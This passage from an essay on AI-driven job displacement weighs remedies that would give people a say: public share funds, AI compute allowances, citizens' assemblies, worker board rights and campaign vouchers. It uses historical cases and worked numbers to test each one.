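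A government can also get power over a company without owning much of it. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the Trump administration required a "golden share" that allows the president to block certain decisions, such as moving jobs abroad. The administration reportedly used it that September to stop the company from idling part of a plant in Illinois. The share gives real influence over displacement to the president rather than to the people affected.

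Someone also has to decide how a public fund votes its shares. Under the Sanders plan, the seven commissioners would decide, and citizens could influence them only by electing the president and senators who choose them. Professional managers at Norway's central bank vote the oil fund's shares and publish their decisions five days before each shareholder meeting. Norwegians can complain about a planned vote, but they cannot tell the fund how to vote.

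A fund could ask citizens how to vote its shares. Suppose they split 60 to 40 in favor of a rule requiring the company to consult staff before automating. If the fund divides its 10 million votes in the same proportion, it casts 6 million for the rule and 4 million against, which adds a net 2 million, or 0.7% of the total. If it casts them all for the rule, it adds 3.6%. Casting them together gives citizens more influence as a group, but the fund then votes the minority's shares against their wishes. Neither method would change the outcome in this company, because the founders decide every vote. In a company with one vote per share, a 10% holder could tip a close vote and would be hard for directors to ignore.

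Sweden tried to give workers ownership on a large scale. In the 1970s the union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that big companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to funds controlled by the unions. If a company earned 10% a year on its equity, the new shares would add 2% to the total each year. The total would double in about 35 years, leaving the funds with half the company. The government introduced a much weaker version in 1984, over fierce opposition from business, and a new government abolished the funds in the early 1990s. The money belonged to public funds rather than individual Swedes, so Parliament could close the funds by an ordinary vote.

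Shares in people's own names would be harder to take back, as the earlier example of a citizen's account suggests, but they would be easier to sell. A family with unpaid bills may sensibly sell shares whose votes it has never used. If enough families do, the votes end up with the people who already have most of them. A rule against selling would prevent this, but it would also make the shares less useful to anyone who needs money.

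### AI as a tool for people to use

Another idea is to distribute AI capacity instead of AI profits. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested that everyone might get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. In 2025 he described a similar scheme for giving everyone a share of the world's AI tokens. Other supporters want a guaranteed right of access to AI. They argue that people who receive money but cannot use the means of production will still depend on whoever controls production.

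With good AI tools, a laid-off designer might run a studio that once needed ten people, and a tenants' group could go through a landlord's court filings in an afternoon. Access to such tools lets people start things without an employer's permission, a form of influence that a union contract does not provide. It gives them much less power over other people's decisions. The designer can work without the agency that used to hire her, but the agency's clients have the same tools and may not need to hire her.

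If people can sell their allowance, most of those who need cash will sell it, and it becomes another form of compensation. Some supporters therefore propose allowances that nobody can transfer. But a company could still pay people to run its jobs under their names. To detect this, an agency would have to monitor how everyone used their allowance, which would give it a good deal of power over citizens.

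How secure people's access is depends on who runs the system. A company that hosts a model can raise its prices, change the model or close an account, and users can do little about it. Access to a downloaded model is much more secure because the developer cannot take it back, but people need hardware to run it, and it will fall behind newer models. Governments may also keep the most capable systems from the public for fear of cyberattacks or biological weapons, in which case equal access would cover only the weaker ones.

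A public computing center would avoid some of these problems. In 2025 California passed a law to plan one, called CalCompute, with labor representatives among the planners, but the law did not fund the machines. People would influence such a center mostly through seats on its governing body. Someone who receives an hour of computing time can decide how to use it, but she has no influence over which models the center trains or who gets priority unless she or her representative helps make the rules.

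### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies give people a say that does not depend on having a job or owning shares. Organizers choose members by lottery, usually adjusting the result to match the population's mix of age, sex and region. The members hear from experts, discuss the question and make recommendations. Everyone has roughly the same chance of being picked, which comes close to the equal opportunity for influence that Kolodny values.

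In 2024 Taiwan asked members of the public how to deal with scammers who were using AI-faked videos of well-known people to advertise bogus investments. The digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and about 450 of the people who replied met online for a day in small groups. They favored making platforms check who their advertisers were and holding platforms liable for losses from scams they failed to remove. In July 2024 the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar provisions.

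That is a better result than most assemblies get, but it is hard to tell how much the assembly influenced the law. The government already wanted to act against fraud, which was making voters angry, and most of the cost fell on foreign platforms such as Facebook. An assembly that recommended limits on automation in Taiwan's own electronics factories would have been a tougher test. The ministry also chose the question, and because the assembly was only advisory, the ministry could have ignored its answer.

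Governments can commit in advance to holding a referendum on a citizens' assembly's proposal. British Columbia did this in 2004, when it asked 160 randomly chosen residents to consider changing how the province elected its legislature. The assembly recommended a new system, and 57.7% of voters supported it in 2005, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed. Although the members could not make law, the commitment prevented politicians from quietly shelving their work. An assembly on AI with the same power could put a rule about staffing or monitoring to a referendum.

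Assemblies do best on reach, because their recommendations can cover a whole country, including graduates whom firms never hired. They are weak on security, because a government that dislikes one assembly's conclusions need not convene another unless a law requires it. Each person's say is also small. In a country with 19 million adults, each adult has about a 1 in 42,000 chance of being one of an assembly's 450 members.

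### Whether competition punishes firms that consult people

All these remedies face the objection that firms that involve people in decisions will lose to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand over more decisions to AI as it becomes cheaper and faster. A company whose staff can delay a new system for six months may lose its customers to competitors in that time.

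The size of the penalty depends on how much of a product's price pays for people's time. Suppose an insurer charges $1,200 a year for a policy, and one customer in ten makes a claim each year. If having a person check each claim costs $30, the checks add $3 to the average policy, or 0.25%. Few customers would switch insurers over that. The penalty is much larger for a translation agency that charges $2 a page for AI output and $12 for output that a human has approved.

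Giving people a say over the rules usually costs much less than putting a person in every transaction. If ten staff representatives each spent 50 hours a year negotiating over AI, at $60 an hour, a company with 2,000 employees would pay $30,000 a year, or $15 per employee. Carrying out their decisions might cost more. Consultation can also save money. Kochan and colleagues found that both sides at Kaiser recognized that leaving staff out often causes the delays managers want to avoid.

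The German and Finnish research partly supports this reply. Companies with worker representatives invested as much as others, and companies did not try to stay just below the size at which the rules applied, which they probably would have done if the rules were expensive. But the research also suggests that board representation costs companies little partly because it changes little. It doesn't show what would happen to a company whose workers could veto automation.

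If a law requires every competitor in a country to give people a say, none of them loses out to domestic rivals by doing so. This works well for hospitals, schools and buses, because patients and passengers mostly have to use local ones, but less well for software or illustration, which customers can buy from abroad. People can therefore keep a say more easily in services used in person than in the online work where AI is advancing fastest.

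### A say in one workplace

A veto at one employer does not give anyone influence over taxes, schools or the news. It can also shift the harm to people who have no say. Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism* describes an agreement, won by a German telecommunications union, that automation would reduce subcontracting before it affected the company's own employees. The members kept their jobs, and the subcontractors' staff, who had no part in the talks, became the first to lose theirs.

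The usual reply is that unions have influence beyond the workplace. Equitable Growth, a research organization that supports stronger unions, argues that democracy at work strengthens democracy in politics, and the fall in voter turnout after American right-to-work laws is consistent with that. In Norway, rights that began in one tire factory also soon covered the whole country. But Norwegian unions had a friendly government, and in the United States unions cover only 10% of workers, so most have no union agreement to build on.

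The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, recommends that Congress make it easier to form unions, through the PRO Act and similar bills. That would give more workers a chance to negotiate over AI, but it would do little for people who have no employer.

### Rights that depend on having workers

These rights have the same commitment problem as payments. When the dockworkers' contract expires in 2030, the union will have to defend its limits on automation against employers who may by then be able to run the ports with fewer people.

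Putting a right into law helps it last, and Norway's rule on the design of work systems has been in force for nearly 50 years. But a law can lose its effect without being repealed. Germany ties workers' board seats to the number of employees. If a company with 2,400 workers used AI to cut its staff to 450, the workers' share of the board would fall from half to nothing, regardless of the company's sales. A works council could continue until there were fewer than five employees, but it would represent only the remaining staff.

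If AI does most of the work, a right to board seats that belongs only to workers will cover fewer people. Legislators could fix part of this by tying the seats to a company's revenue and letting a wider group elect them, such as former employees or local residents. Workers have board seats because they contribute labor, while residents would have them because the company's decisions affect their lives. Shareholders would resist this change.

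Voting shares and citizens' assemblies avoid the problem because people don't need a job to use them. They still need a government willing to set them up and not interfere with them, and a government that no longer relied on its citizens might do neither. As with payments, it is safest to get these rights early. Swedish unions proposed their funds when the unions were at their strongest, and the funds still did not last.

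### What organized groups could win

Groups whose losses are concentrated have mostly won protection for their own jobs, through bans on layoffs, promises of new hires, or limits on certain machines. They have also won rights to information, which employers grant fairly easily. Creative workers' consent clauses are similar to the job protections, since each clause protects a particular performer or writer.

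Remedies that would reach more people are harder to win. No single union would gain enough from a public fund with voting shares to pay for a long campaign, while founders who would lose control of their companies have a strong reason to spend heavily against it. Governments can easily grant an assembly that is only advisory, so it is likely to stay advisory. Access to AI may be the easiest remedy to win, because the companies that sell AI would gain customers.

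A say might be easier to win if it comes with a payment, because people will campaign for money. The Hyundai settlement already combines the two in a small way, assuming its 15 shares per member are ordinary voting shares. With about 40,000 members, that comes to 600,000 shares, or roughly 0.3% of the company. If the union won the same number every year and nobody sold any, members would hold 10% after about 33 years. They would also need to vote together, which is difficult when the shares are held in individual accounts. A trust that held the shares for members and voted them as a block would give them modest but growing influence from the same payment.

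A national dividend could work similarly. The fund could send each citizen a ballot with the payment, asking how the fund should vote on a few important questions, such as whether a company must consult staff before large layoffs. More Alaskans vote when they get a larger check just before an election, so a ballot might get more attention if it arrives with money. Citizens might still vote for whatever raises next year's dividend.

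Since 2017, Seattle has given residents four $25 vouchers that they can spend only on donations to candidates for city office. At $100 each, 76,000 people could, without giving up any income, match the $7.6 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores. In most elections, though, fewer than one in ten residents have used their vouchers. If 5% of the 250 million American adults used $100 in vouchers under a national program, candidates would receive $1.25 billion from donors, most of whom would be giving for the first time. The next Congress could abolish the program, and the members most likely to want that would be those whose opponents the vouchers had helped.
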